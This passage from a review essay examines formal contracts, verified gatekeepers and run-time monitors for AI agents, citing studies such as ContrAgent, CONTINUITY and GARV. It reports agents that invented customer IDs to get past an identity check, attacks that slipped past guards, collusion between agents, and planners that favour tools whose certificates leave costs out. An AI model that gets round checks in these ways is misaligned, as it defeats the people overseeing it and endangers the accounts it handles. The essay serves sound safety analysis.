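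ContrAgent checks whether all its contracts could hold at once, but it doesn't prove that one contract's guarantee establishes another's assumption. Xiao and colleagues call their formulation "a first step" toward composing contracts. Each counter also belongs to a single session, so two agents in separate sessions could each stay under a spending limit but exceed it together.

*CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) does require one guarantee to establish the next assumption, but between the stages of a single action. Zheng and Yang, who founded the security company ZAST.AI, give the example of a payment to a merchant's nickname. A policy gateway approves the payment. An adapter then looks up the nickname and substitutes an attacker's account number. The final check passes because the adapter's signature is genuine and the tool is on the approved list. Under CONTINUITY, each stage has a contract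 listing the fields the stage must preserve and the changes it may make. The adapter may replace the nickname only if it has evidence signed by a trusted directory, and the final permit works only once.

Zheng and Yang tested 32 kinds of fault in four fields, for a total of 2,560 attacks. None succeeded against the full system, while the best incomplete version let 65.6% through. All 700 harmless tasks finished automatically, and all 200 ambiguous ones went to review. Because the program's designers also wrote the attacks, these results show only that it does what they intended, and Zheng and Yang say the results do not estimate the risk in real use. Two payments can also each have a complete chain of evidence when the account cannot cover both, so the final stage would need a policy that tracks the total.

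*GARV* (Das, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) tracks the state through a robot's entire plan. The paper starts with a plan that has a single command, `goto(hall)`. The route to the hall crosses a forbidden construction area, but a monitor that checks only the command finds nothing wrong. GARV expands each command into all the routes the navigation software might take and searches them for a violation. Its certificate is valid only if the expansion includes every route the software can produce.

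In 28 designed cases, GARV exposed all 12 hidden hazards and gave the right answer for the other 16. In 14 cases with plans from a language model, it found two unsafe plans that the ordinary monitor had accepted, and interface errors prevented any verdict in five. Das and colleagues then ran 90 tests with a forbidden area placed on the shortest route. GARV found a safe detour in 72 and none within the length limit in the other 18. Deleting the forbidden area from the map gave the same answers, so those tests don't show a need for the more elaborate method. That method should matter more for rules about order, such as visiting a checkpoint before entering an area. All the tests used fixed maps and no physical robot.

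None of the four estimates a probability of failure, which the layered architecture by Bensalem and colleagues requires for each layer.

### Worlds that are hard to model

The relevant state in the event example is little more than a balance and some holds. An agent with a web browser and an email account can affect far more, and critics doubt that anyone could model that much state accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, which then weakens the guarantee by the right amount. They add that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Both replies are reasonable, although the first requires someone to know how uncertain the model should be.

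They also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is less convincing, because a dangerous plan needs only one sequence of actions that works, while a verifier has to account for everything that might go wrong. The AI system's knowledge of the world may also be in a form that nobody can inspect.

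Writing the specification is a separate difficulty. Dantas and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4o translated task descriptions into a formal planning language. Its translations were grammatical 96.1% of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8% of the time. The best specially trained model got the meaning right 34.2% of the time. Today's models are far stronger, so these figures are probably out of date. But a mistranslated rule would still get past a gatekeeper, just as a misstated theorem gets past a proof checker.

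Some harms may have no adequate formal definition. Formalizing the rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice would require a detailed model of what people do with advice, and people disagree about what counts as harm. Engineers can use something measurable as a proxy, but Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a proxy can stop tracking harm once a capable system optimizes for it. They point out, fairly, that most other approaches to AI safety need formal objectives too, but a certificate that a system satisfies a proxy still doesn't guarantee that it avoids the harm itself.

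One recommendation is to start with tasks whose specifications are simple, such as a DNA synthesizer that provably can't make certain pathogens. A whole system can also be easier to specify than its parts. For example, nobody has a formal definition of recognizing a pedestrian correctly, but engineers can define what it means for a car not to hit one.

### Effects and people outside the contract

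A gatekeeper controls only the actions that pass through it. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) therefore explicitly require every effect that the agent can have on the outside world to go through the checked interface, a condition they call *effect exclusivity*. They verify the software that carries out a model's requests, assuming only that the model picks actions from a fixed list. The proof covers every possible sequence of those actions.

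The argument is another refinement proof. An abstract model of the software obeys the policy whatever actions it receives, and every step of the real software matches a step of the abstract one. The policy can refer to the current state, so it could include a rule like b − h ≥ 5,000 if the modeled state contained the balance and the holds. Moon and Varshney carried out the proof in Dafny for PocketFlow, a small framework for building agents. The trusted base still includes the policy, the Dafny tools and the claim of effect exclusivity. A bug in the operating system could let the agent bypass the policy, so Moon and Varshney recommend also running the verified software inside an ordinary sandbox.

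An agent can also do harm without taking any forbidden action. Of the AgentDojo attacks that got past ContrAgent, 82% involved no malicious tool call. Some only inserted the attacker's text into the agent's reply to the user. Moon and Varshney likewise exclude truthfulness and deception from their guarantee.

People outside the system haven't agreed to any contract. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing each person by a set of possible behaviors, without probabilities, and requiring the specification to hold for every behavior in the set. This is a very weak rely condition. If the venue might charge any amount at any time, the gatekeeper can't certify anything that gives the venue access to the account. The company could instead move the event's budget into a separate account with no overdraft. The venue could then take the whole budget but not the payroll money, so the payroll rule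 would no longer depend on how the venue behaves.

The developers of different AI agents could adopt a common contract, but Dantas and colleagues warn that checking each agent separately can't detect collusion, failures that spread from one agent to another, or misplaced trust between agents. Spera's theorem about combined capabilities describes one such failure. Both multi-agent studies in Dantas and colleagues' review avoided this difficulty by treating the whole group as a single sequential system.

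They also report that when agents remember everything they have observed but can't see one another's internal state, no algorithm can decide, for every such system, what a group of agents could force to happen by working together. This rules out a general method for predicting collusion, but its effects can sometimes still be prevented. The bank in the event example doesn't have to work out what the agents might achieve together, because it doesn't let any of them make b − h less than 5,000. This approach works when the harm can be ruled out by an invariant that some gatekeeper can enforce. It wouldn't stop two agents from agreeing on prices through messages that look harmless individually.

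Combining several gatekeepers raises the same issue. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han and colleagues, 2026) states a result about combining run-time monitors. The result assumes that no two monitors observe the same kind of event, so it doesn't cover a spending monitor and a fraud monitor that both watch payments.

### Planners that look for gaps

Unlike ordinary software, an AI agent may look for a way around a check that has refused its action. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of two open-weight models on customer-service tasks. When the safety system blocked the legitimate route, agents invented customer IDs to get past the identity check. The system blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Dantas and colleagues call this loss of useful work the *verifier tax* and rate the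 evidence for it as very uncertain because it comes from a single study.

On SOPBench, by contrast, the agent completed nearly as many permitted tasks with ContrAgent's guard as without it. The models and tasks were different, and ContrAgent also shows the agent which contract it violated and, in some cases, what to do instead. Dantas and colleagues report that the Agent-C system, which generates a permitted alternative to a forbidden call, raised GPT-5's task completion from 66.1% to 70.6%. The effect of checking on task completion therefore seems to depend heavily on what happens after a refusal.

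The invented IDs also show why an agent's own statements can't establish that a precondition holds. If a certificate assumes that the customer has logged in, the gatekeeper has to check this with the login system. Ng and colleagues likewise argue that a system should accept a task as complete only with evidence it can check independently, such as a new run of the tests. Of the 12 agent systems they examined, only two documented such a requirement.

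A proof like Moon and Varshney's shows that no sequence of modeled actions breaks the policy. But a planner can still benefit from anything the model omits. In the event example, the original certificate for raising the guest count left out a $600 expense. A planner under pressure to get plans approved would tend to prefer tools whose certificates leave something out, even if it didn't intend to deceive anyone. The average tool's rate of omissions would then underestimate the risk, because the planner doesn't choose tools at random.

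One defense is to compare the predicted state with the actual state after every action. Dalrymple and colleagues include such monitors in their design for a self-driving car, which switches to a backup when the world model's assumptions fail. The architecture by Bensalem and colleagues limits how long an agent may act before the next checkpoint. In the original event plan, the gatekeeper would compare the predicted $8,000 with the actual $7,400 after action 3 and stop before paying the caterer. The comparison catches an omission only after the action, so it works best when no single action can do serious or irreversible damage.
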